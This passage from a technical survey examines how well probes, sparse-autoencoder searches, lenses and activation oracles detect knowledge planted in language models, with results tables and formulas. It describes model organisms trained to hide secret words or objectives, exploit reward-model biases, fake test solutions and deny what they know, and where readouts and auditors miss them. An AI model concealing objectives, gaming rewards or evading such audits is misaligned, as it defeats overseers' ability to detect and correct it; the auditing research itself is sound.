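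Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, made a before-and-after comparison of this kind, though they were planting characters and not facts. They gave models 15 historical personas, among them Darwin, and collected false statements that each persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They put the scores on a common scale,

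$$c(x) = \frac{s(x) - \mu_F}{\mu_T - \mu_F}$$

where $\mu_F$ and $\mu_T$ are the probe's mean scores for ordinary false and true statements. False statements then average 0 and true ones 1. The lift is the change in $c(x)$ from before training to after it.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 question-and-answer pairs per character made the model adopt the character's identity in 98.4% of answers, but the lift for the character's false beliefs was only 0.05. A more thorough method, training on a written description of the character and self-descriptions in the character's voice, gave a lift of 0.124. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave broadly. The lift in that test was 0.28 for false statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators.

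The persona experiments also show how a truth probe can miss knowledge that the model has. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted another probe to separate false claims that a persona would have accepted from false claims on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. A truth probe therefore detects almost none of the model's knowledge of what a person such as Darwin would have believed.

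Training can rotate the truth direction, so a probe fitted on the unplanted model may read the wrong direction in the planted one. The cosine between the directions before and after training was about 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for the more thorough persona training. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe for each fine-tuned model and used the common scale to compare scores. It seems best to report results from the original probe as well. For emergent misalignment, the original probe gave equal or larger lifts. For the more thorough persona training, it did not reproduce one of the two main effects, a drop in the scores of modern truths that the persona's era rejected.

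The format of the input can matter as much as the training. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text and applied it to statements inside a chat template. At layer 56 of the Llama model, the probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it fell to chance on ordinary facts that the model had certainly learned.

They also caution that truth probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than belief. This is a particular worry for planted facts, because training on 40,000 documents that assert a claim makes the model treat the claim as more likely text, whether or not the model comes to believe it. A sham-trained copy doesn't remove this confound unless its documents repeat the claim just as often, for example by describing it as a common mistake.

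### Do neighbouring beliefs move too?

A restricted model is unlikely to have learned the exact sentence an auditor tests, so it matters whether a probe can detect planted knowledge through its consequences. The experiments mentioned earlier on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters tested this with three false claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes (40,000 documents), the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II (60,000), and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are (80,000).

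The probe was simpler than logistic regression. Its direction is the difference between the mean activations for true and for false statements,

$$w = \mu_T - \mu_F, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x)$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ are now vectors. The experimenter fitted it on true and false Spanish–English translations, at the middle layer. In the 8B model it averaged 93.5% accuracy across the test datasets.

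Each planted claim had 20 statements that it makes more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated statements. For example, the claim that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 makes it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. The table gives the average probe score before planting, with the change afterwards in brackets.

| Planted claim | Model | The claim itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
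|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | 0.27 (+0.53) | 0.48 (+0.27) | 0.40 (−0.06) |
| Cake baking | 8B | 0.09 (+0.38) | 0.47 (−0.02) | 0.40 (−0.05) |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 (+0.05) | 0.82 (+0.05) | 0.38 (0) |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 (+0.09) | 0.68 (−0.06) | 0.29 (−0.03) |
| Variable mathematics | 3B | 0.68 (+0.21) | 0.64 (+0.10) | 0.59 (−0.22) |
| Variable mathematics | 8B | 0.40 (+0.54) | 0.44 (+0.16) | 0.54 (−0.26) |

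The score for the planted claim rose in all six models. The scores for its consequences rose in all three 3B models but in only one of the 8B models. An auditor who tested only consequences in the 8B models would have detected the variable mathematics claim and missed the other two. It isn't clear whether the cake instructions failed to affect related beliefs in the 8B model or affected them in a way that this probe doesn't detect. Slocum and colleagues' much larger model did use planted facts in indirect tasks, so the lack of a rise in the probe's score on related statements is weak evidence that the model can't draw the inference.

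The dwarf planet claim shows why the unplanted twin is necessary. The probe gave that claim a score of 0.85 in the 8B model before the model had been given any documents about MakeMake II. With a cutoff of 0.5, that score would have counted as detecting the planted fact in a model that had not learned it.

Planting also made the probe worse at separating true statements from false ones in general. In the unplanted 8B model, the probe scored plainly true statements 0.88 higher on average than plainly false ones. This gap fell to 0.78 after planting falsehoods about cakes, 0.73 for the dwarf planet and 0.67 for mathematics, and refitting the probe did not restore it. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap at 0.88 and 0.89, which suggests that the false content reduced it. But training on mathematics problems with nothing false in them also cut the gap, to 0.75, so a change of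 subject may explain much of the effect.

### Stored, but not where the probe looks

Even a model that has learned a fact can fail to answer a direct question about it if the fact is not linked to the words in the question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies, so they knew exactly what each model could have learned and from which sentences.

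In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The model memorised these almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it got 9.7% right. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, it got 96.6% right.

They found out why by probing the trained model. They froze it, apart from a small adjustment to its input embeddings, and fitted linear classifiers to the last layer at six points in each biography, just before each of the six details. This tested how early in the biography a classifier could predict a given detail, such as the employer.

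- With one fixed biography per person, accuracy for the employer was between 1.2% and 2.4% at every earlier point. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. At the last token before the employer's name, accuracy jumped to 99.5%.
- With five varied and shuffled biographies, accuracy was 99.9% from the first point, when the model had processed little more than the person's name.

In the fixed-order version, the model could predict that Anya worked for Meta from her birth date, her birthplace of Princeton and her communications studies at MIT, without linking the employer to her name. Varying the order removes this shortcut because the employer sometimes comes first.

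Allen-Zhu and Li also ran a probe on the name alone, without the biography, and the probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. An auditor who used that probe on the fixed-biography model would have concluded that it contained almost no information about these people's jobs, even though it could complete every biography. Asking the model questions would not have helped, since the fine-tuned model failed those too.

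Replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence of the single biography raised the probe's accuracy for the employer at the first point from 1.2% to 53.1%. Adding biographies of other people also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left the original biographies unchanged, accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and probing showed that their details were more closely tied to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead had no such benefit.

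This result poses a problem for probing domain-restricted models. A model trained on mathematics and chemistry may learn a few facts about people, perhaps from a biographical note that recurs word for word in many textbooks. But its training data lacks the large, varied body of text about people that would teach it to attach such facts to names. These facts may therefore be stored in the form that probes are worst at finding, whereas varied synthetic documents plant facts in the form that probes find most easily.

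Later experiments have mostly extended these findings. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the pattern held in models with 1 billion parameters and 20 million invented people, and that another group confirmed it in a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Their follow-up on using knowledge, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), found that models retrieve stored facts well but do poorly on even simple classifications based on them, such as whether a stored number is odd or even. *Facts in Stats* (2025), another controlled study with invented facts, also finds that low diversity in the training text can impair generalisation. A part of the same series that compares model architectures, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), still rewrites each biography with randomly chosen sentences at every exposure, so that models store the facts and not the wording of a template.

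### How many examples a probe needs

A probe can also miss linearly readable knowledge because its training set is too small or too narrow. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for three properties of a conversation: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training examples, and the tests used 14 separate collections of conversations.

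The instruction probe is the starkest case. Trained on 80 examples that one language model had written from a short general description, it reached an AUROC of 0.552 on Gemma-3-27B-IT, barely above chance. With 590 such examples it reached 0.665. Checkervarty also trained the same kind of probe on conversations from the test collections themselves, and it averaged 0.98. The activations therefore contained the information, but an auditor using the 80 examples would have seen almost no sign of it.

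To compare properties, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC after $n$ examples, $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level that the curve approaches, and $k$ sets how sharply it rises. At $n = m$ the probe has made half of its eventual gain, so $m$ is called the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for the high-stakes and harm probes and 164 for the instruction probe. Half the gain is not much to rely on for a claim of absence. Setting the gain to 90% gives $n = m \cdot 9^{1/k}$, or nine times the half-gain size when $k = 1$.

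The difference between the probes was mostly due to coverage. Following instructions includes several kinds of case, such as answering from a supplied document, switching to a new document when the user provides one, and not refusing a harmless request. When Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind, the half-gain size was only about 11 generated examples, against 7 for the other two properties. But a probe trained on one kind of instruction-following scored an average AUROC of only about 0.80 on the others, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes situations.

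Checkervarty gives a rough rule for the extra data this requires. If a property has $K$ kinds of case, and a probe trained on one kind scores an AUROC of $T$ on the others, then a mixed training set needs about

$$R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind would. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 collections with real examples, and for 8 of 13 with generated ones.

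Knowledge of minds is probably more like instruction-following than high stakes. Suppose it has six kinds, including false beliefs, desires, intentions and deception, and that $T$ is 0.6. Then $R = 1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.4 = 5$. With 11 examples per kind, the half-gain size would be 55, and 90% of the gain would take about 500 examples if $k = 1$. These figures for minds are invented, but they show how a set of 80 stories about swapped milk could be far too small. No number of milk stories would make up for leaving out deception if training on one doesn't transfer to the other.

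Positive examples are sometimes scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Adding many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 or more positives, the benefit almost vanished. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the language model's style. Probes on larger models mostly needed fewer examples, so a number that works for a large general model may not be enough for a small restricted one.

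The "reliable" in Tyagi and Heimersheim's title is conditional, because they kept only examples for which the model demonstrably knew the right answer. A failure would therefore reflect on the probe and not on the model's knowledge. Researchers cannot apply that filter to a restricted model, because they are trying to find out whether it knows anything. They can instead use planted copies that have passed their behavioural checks, and increase the number and variety of the probe's training examples until its accuracy on those copies levels off. They can then use the same training set on the restricted model.

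## Feature searches and other open-ended readouts tested on planted knowledge

A supervised probe detects only the property that its labels describe. An auditor who fits probes for false beliefs, desires and deception won't learn from them whether a mathematics-and-chemistry model has also learned the concept of embarrassment. To find concepts that nobody labeled, auditors use open-ended readouts, which turn activations into words or short descriptions. A person or an AI agent then searches these for signs of the excluded subjects. Researchers have tested several readouts on models with planted secrets. The readouts recovered some of the secrets, but in most of these tests, asking the model a good set of questions recovered more.

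### From activations to words

| Method | Input | Output | What the researcher chooses beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Activation vectors with labels | A score for one property | The property and its labelled examples |
| SAE feature search | Activation vectors | A list of features with labels | Prompts, layer, and the text that trains the SAE |
| Logit lens | One activation vector | A ranked list of tokens | Prompts and layer |
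| Jacobian lens | One activation vector | A ranked list of tokens | Prompts, layer, and sample texts for an average |
| Activation oracle | Activation vectors and a question | An answer in plain language | Prompts, layer, and the question |

In an SAE feature search, many features are active at once, and some respond only to grammar or turn up in almost any text. The searcher therefore has to rank them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, score each feature $f$ by

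$$-\,\bar{a}_f \log d_f$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation over the stretch of text under study, and $d_f$, a share between 0 and 1, is how often the feature is active in general. A feature that is active nearly everywhere has a $d_f$ near 1, so its score is near zero.

The logit lens borrows the last step of the language model itself. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final activation vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step early, to the vector $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer $\ell$:

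$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is readable only if layer $\ell$ uses roughly the same directions for the same words as the final layer, and early layers often don't.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change in $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would change the final vector at that position and every later one, then average over a thousand sample texts:

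$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the top tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Barez and colleagues note that the readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, and that the basic lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token.

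That last limit may be worse in a restricted model. Training on mathematics and chemistry does little to teach a model a useful output direction for a word like "jealous". If such a model represented somebody's jealousy, either lens might well return chemical terms.

An activation oracle is a copy of the language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built, the question comes with a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the vector $v_i$ goes into the placeholder's own activation $h_i$:

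$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives each inserted vector the same length as the activation it is added to. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of predicting the tokens before or after the inserted activations. None of the training activations came from the planted models on which the oracles were later tested.

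An oracle will usually answer even when the activations contain little relevant information. It can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, a problem known as text inversion. This makes oracles hard to use on a restricted model. An oracle made from the restricted model itself may be unable to describe minds. One made from a general model might recover the story about Noor and her oat milk from the activations, then use its own knowledge of people to say what she believes.

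### Secret words

The simplest planted secret is a single word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy has its own secret noun, which it gives hints about but never says, even if the player guesses it. The training conversations don't contain the noun, so the model has to infer it from the hints in them.

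To find the word, Cywiński and colleagues averaged the logit lens probabilities at layer 32 over the model's whole response, dropped every token the model had said, and took the top candidates. For the SAE, they took the features with the highest average activation and matched them to words using a prepared table. They tried ten prompts on each model.

| Method | Models whose word it found at least once in ten tries | Correct guesses over all tries |
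|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before any game | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Giving the hints to another model | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top candidate | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, top five | 55% | 35% |

Conditions were nearly ideal for the logit lens. Each secret was a single token, the model was using it constantly, and the researchers chose layer 32 because the secret often appeared there in these same models. Even so, the lens's top candidate was right at least once for only 7 of the 20 models, while another language model correctly guessed 19 of the 20 words from the hints.

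In the follow-up in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues made the task harder by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data, since a small, uniform training set can leave artificial traces in the activations. They checked that each model had learned its secret word by asking it to give hints about a word of its choice, and a successful model kept choosing the secret word. Prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it, was among the most effective techniques for eliciting the secret. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less.

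Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracle on the harder models and got the word right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier readout, which used the logit lens. This 4% isn't directly comparable with the 16.5% in the table, because the training mix, the prompts and the scoring had all changed. A sensitivity figure for the logit lens depends on the prompts as much as on the lens. The new prompts asked for the secret, so the researchers recorded the model's activations while it was refusing to answer, not while it was composing hints.

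An oracle's threshold for accepting answers also matters. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on a secret-word task was 46.6% when every answer counted. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. That left 19.4% of the items, with 94.3% of the answers correct. The stricter threshold helps someone who wants to rely on what the oracle reports, but it weakens claims of absence, because the oracle returns nothing on about four-fifths of the items even though each of them contains a secret.

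Yes-or-no questions can mislead in a similar way. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, one oracle had an accuracy of 50%, but an AUROC of 0.83 when they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". An auditor who asked such an oracle whether a model was thinking about somebody's beliefs, and read only the answers, could repeatedly get "No" even if the model had extensive social knowledge.

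Karvonen and colleagues also planted facts about people, which is closer to the case of a restricted model. They invented 100 people with six attributes each, such as a favourite food and board game, and trained models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They recorded the activations while the model processed only "My name is" and the name. When asked for the attributes, the oracles were right about 14% of the time on three open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, the open models scored about 5%. Yet the models trained on the planted facts correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these people.

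The facts may have been hard to read from those activations by any method. On a related set of invented people, supervised linear probes reached only 25%, and the planted models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions. Still, an auditor would have been badly wrong to take the oracle's 14% as a measure of what the model knew.

### A blind search by human teams

In the secret-word experiments, the researchers already knew what kind of secret to look for. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group planted an objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective.

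The secret concerned reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The model was first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It was then trained to exploit 47 of them without ever revealing why. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned to pursue high scores in general.

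Three of the four teams worked out the objective. The fastest solution took one researcher 90 minutes. That team gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active SAE features until they found one for reward-model biases, which led them to the planted documents.

The researchers later found a simpler explanation for this result, which had looked like hidden knowledge read directly from the model. A search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning found the same documents from the same sentence, without looking inside the model. The feature and the search engine may both have been detecting text about AI systems misbehaving.

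SAEs did better on a different query, an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the training data for such a recipe turns up only recipes, but some of the SAE features active while the model wrote one were for reward-model biases. Switching these features on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared, so the model was using them.

The game is limited as a positive control. It had one planted model and no clean one, so it gives no false-positive rate. All three successful teams had access to the training data and found the documents there, while the team without access failed. A restricted model's training data would contain no such set of documents, because the knowledge would have come in unintentionally from chemistry textbooks. Anthropic later designed a blind game in which a human auditor working with an AI agent has to say which of five models are saboteurs. Two of the five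 are not, and they serve as negative controls.

The original SAE had an advantage too, since it had been trained on the planted documents, as *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports. The replication rebuilt the planted model from Llama 3.3 70B and used an ordinary SAE. One of the 20 strongest features was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the planted documents. But in the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor of a mathematics-and-chemistry model would probably see it as a chemistry feature and dismiss it.

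The text used to train the SAE is therefore part of the method being tested. If researchers train the SAE for their planted copies on the planted documents, but train the SAE for the restricted model on chemistry alone, the control will overstate the search's sensitivity.

Researchers have run similar tests on newer readouts. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens returned "reward" and "bias" on a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and "secretly" and "trick" on one disposed to write malicious code. These examples don't give a detection rate. Anthropic has also tested natural language autoencoders on another variant of the auditing-game model. These autoencoders translate an activation into text and learn by rebuilding the activation from that text. Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that they succeeded 12–15% of the time, four to five times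 as often as the baselines.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Four human teams are too few to estimate a rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit hundreds of times with no memory of earlier runs. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. Two ways of planting each behaviour, combined with two ways of training the model not to confess to it, gave 56 models.

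The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it wrote ten predictions, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools only widened the range of prompts. Success rose to 58.0% when a helper model wrote a batch of varied text openings and the planted model continued them as plain text, without the chat format. It was 51.6% when a helper wrote the start of the model's answers, and 53.2% when a helper had the model write the user's side of a conversation.

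Tools that used the model's internals did worse. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of planted model. Activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but only in the models that were easiest to audit. In the models trained more robustly against confession, the investigator did slightly worse on average with access to internals, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

These figures don't mean that the readouts were empty. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the investigator and had a judge who knew the planted behaviour mark which outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools surfaced evidence that the investigator then failed to use, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They describe several ways this happened:

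- One model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator went on asking general questions about coding and puzzles.
- Another model grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, and the investigator took it for sycophancy.
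- Pushing a model's activations towards honesty often made it admit to misconduct it had never learned. The investigator followed these false leads, and success fell to 22.3%.
- In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it.

SAE features sometimes led the investigator to ask the right questions. With one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. SAE features about governance and regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14, but with each of two tools that only widened its range of questions, it succeeded in 15.

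Training a model to hold planted knowledge can also give it unintended traits. In the first version of AuditBench, an error in the training data led some models to end their answers with an invented user reply. This occurred in 20.3% of sampled transcripts, and Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the affected models. In a positive control, a readout that detected such a trait would be credited with detecting the planted knowledge, unless a sham-trained copy had the same fault.

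AuditBench measures only sensitivity, because all 56 models have something to find. The investigator knows this and gets ten guesses. Someone auditing a restricted model has to be able to conclude that there is nothing to find, and an investigator that always submits ten guesses can't do that.

### What the model would have said anyway

The comparisons with chat in AuditBench suggest that a readout can look useful on a planted model even when its user could have learned just as much by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they built 720 models to control for it.

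Each model is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma-2-2B that gets ten named facts about a case and answers yes or no. The question might be whether to buy a car, given facts such as its year, brand, colour and horsepower. The planted rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the ten facts. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed the planted rule in more than 95% of validation cases, so there is little doubt that the planting worked.

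They then varied whether and how the models were trained to explain their answers. One group was trained on answers alone. A second was also trained to give the true reason for each answer, and a third was also trained to give a false reason, taken from a decoy rule that uses entirely different facts. They trained 20 models for each combination of the three groups, four rule sizes and three kinds of decision, or 720 in total.

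In the test, GPT-5.1 gets ten cases with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on those cases, and works out a rule for predicting the answers. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 further cases, and the score is the share of the model's answers to these that it predicts correctly. The equivalent of questioning the model is to start its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

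| Added to the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

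The gradient method calculates, for each fact, how much the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if the fact's input vectors changed slightly. Relevance patching refines this method. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, these two methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing, a method for following a computation from feature to feature, gave no reliable gain. When the model had learned to give its true reason, its own explanation worked better than any of the tools.

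Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the questions and answers so far, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that any investigator could reach, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

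The term $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer once everything else is known. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero even for a perfect readout. Planted models that readily explain their rules are therefore poorly suited to testing readouts.

Accuracy understates what the gradient methods found, because predicting the answers also requires knowing the exact cut-offs in the rule. Zhong and colleagues separately scored whether the investigator had named the right facts, using F1, which penalises both wrong and missing facts. Without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. But a simple program, given that the rule was a decision tree, tried out trees that fitted the ten answers and reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% accuracy in the three groups without using any model internals. So someone who knew what form the rule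 took could have achieved most of the gain without looking inside the model.

To find out why the logit lens and SAEs failed, Zhong and colleagues took 80 of the car-buying models and used each method to give every fact an importance score. They then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which fact was being scored (colour or brand, say), and how much additional variation depended on whether the planted rule used the fact.

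| Method | Variation explained by which fact it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by rarity as well as strength | 32.9% | 0.2% |

The logit lens mostly detected that the text mentioned colour, and could barely detect whether colour affected the decision. In Zhong and colleagues' terms, it picks up the representation of the task but not the computation of the decision. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the investigator, which yielded only small improvements over relevance patching.

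*Pando* tests whether a tool can tell what a model *does* with a fact, whereas an auditor checking a claim of absence in a restricted model first wants to know whether the concept is present at all. A readout that responds strongly to the subject of the text might be good at that, so its failure on *Pando* doesn't rule it out. But the same tendency could produce false alarms, since a story full of people will put words for people into the readout of any model that keeps track of its input. The gradient methods avoid this, but they are not really open-ended, because they need a particular output to explain, such as "yes" minus "no".

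### Calibrating the whole chain

An open-ended search has at least three places to fail. The readout has to contain evidence, somebody has to form the right hypothesis from it, and they have to confirm that hypothesis and report it. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the sensitivity of the whole search is

$$P(\text{evidence}) \times P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{evidence}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{hypothesis})$$

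With invented rates of 80%, 50% and 60%, this comes to 24%. Researchers who already knew the answer and checked only whether the readout contained evidence of it would report 80%. A positive control for a feature search therefore has to include whoever reads the features. The same person or agent has to examine the planted copies, the sham-trained copies and the restricted model, with the same instructions and amount of time for each, and must be free to report finding nothing.

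The test also needs a second run in which the investigator can only question the model. Suppose questioning alone exposes 24 of 40 planted copies, and adding a readout exposes those 24 and two more. The combined method has a sensitivity of 65%, but the readout found only 2 of the 16 copies that questioning missed, or 12.5%. The second figure is more relevant to an auditor, who usually turns to readouts because questioning has found nothing. If the readout also raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models, an empty readout is only about 1.09 times as likely when the knowledge is absent as when it is present (95% against 87.5%).

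The planted copies should thus include many that contain knowledge their outputs don't reveal. The reason they don't reveal it matters, because AuditBench models have learned to hide their knowledge, whereas a restricted model with a little social knowledge presumably just can't put it into words. The *Pando* models trained only on answers are a closer match to the restricted model, as are Allen-Zhu and Li's models that could complete a biography but not answer a question about the person in it.

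## Planted knowledge about users and about the model itself

Most of the models in these readout tests hold planted words, habits or decision rules. A few experiments instead plant knowledge about the user or about the model's own situation, which is closer to what a domain-restricted model should lack. In one, an auditor using SAE features correctly named a user's gender 87% of the time, but in another, none of 50 readouts could reliably show whether a model had recognised a test.

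### A user's gender

Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman and another to treat every user as a man. The training set has 500 first-person questions whose answers depend on gender. For example, when a user asks how much iron to take each day, the first copy learns to recommend 18 mg, because of menstrual blood loss, and the second 8 mg. No conversation states the user's gender outright, so each copy has to infer it from answers like these.

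Another 150 conversations train the models to deny that they know the user's gender. The user asks "What is my gender?" and the assistant replies that it can't tell. An early version often confused questions about the user with questions about itself, so Cywiński and colleagues added 75 conversations in which the assistant explains that, as an AI, it has no gender.

They confirmed the planting with 400 two-choice questions, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. The trained models did about as well as ordinary Gemma did when its prompt included the user's gender. Without that information, ordinary Gemma did no better than chance.

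The readouts are tested with an auditor, the smaller model Gemma 3 4B, which receives one prompt, the response to it and one method's output. The auditor is told that the target model has learned the user's gender and has to guess which it is. Some prompts are everyday questions, such as how to improve your posture at a desk. Others are direct, such as "Settle a bet for me, am I a man or a woman?" The readouts use activations from layer 23 at words such as "I" and "my". The table shows the share of correct guesses, where chance is 50%.

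| Added to the prompt and response | Everyday prompts | Everyday prompts, readout from ordinary Gemma | Direct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% | – | 50.5% |
| Logit lens | 68.2% | 51.5% | 66.2% |
| Words whose input vectors resemble the activation | 55.7% | 49.3% | 57.9% |
| SAE features, as written descriptions | 85.4% | 50.0% | 87.0% |
| SAE features, as lists of similar words | 57.6% | 42.4% | 60.7% |
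| Response with random noise in the activations | – | – | 57.1% |
| Response with more random word choice | – | – | 59.8% |
| Response after many examples of leaked secrets | – | – | 56.1% |
| Response whose opening the researchers wrote | – | – | 95.5% |
| User's next message, as the model writes it | – | – | 97.7% |

Ordinary Gemma serves as the negative control. Its readouts didn't help the auditor, so the gains come from the planted training and not from gendered words in the prompts. But the control can't give a false-positive rate, because the auditor has to answer "male" or "female" even when no gender was planted. The percentages are also of prompts from only two planted models, so they can't show how often an SAE would find the gender in other models trained this way.

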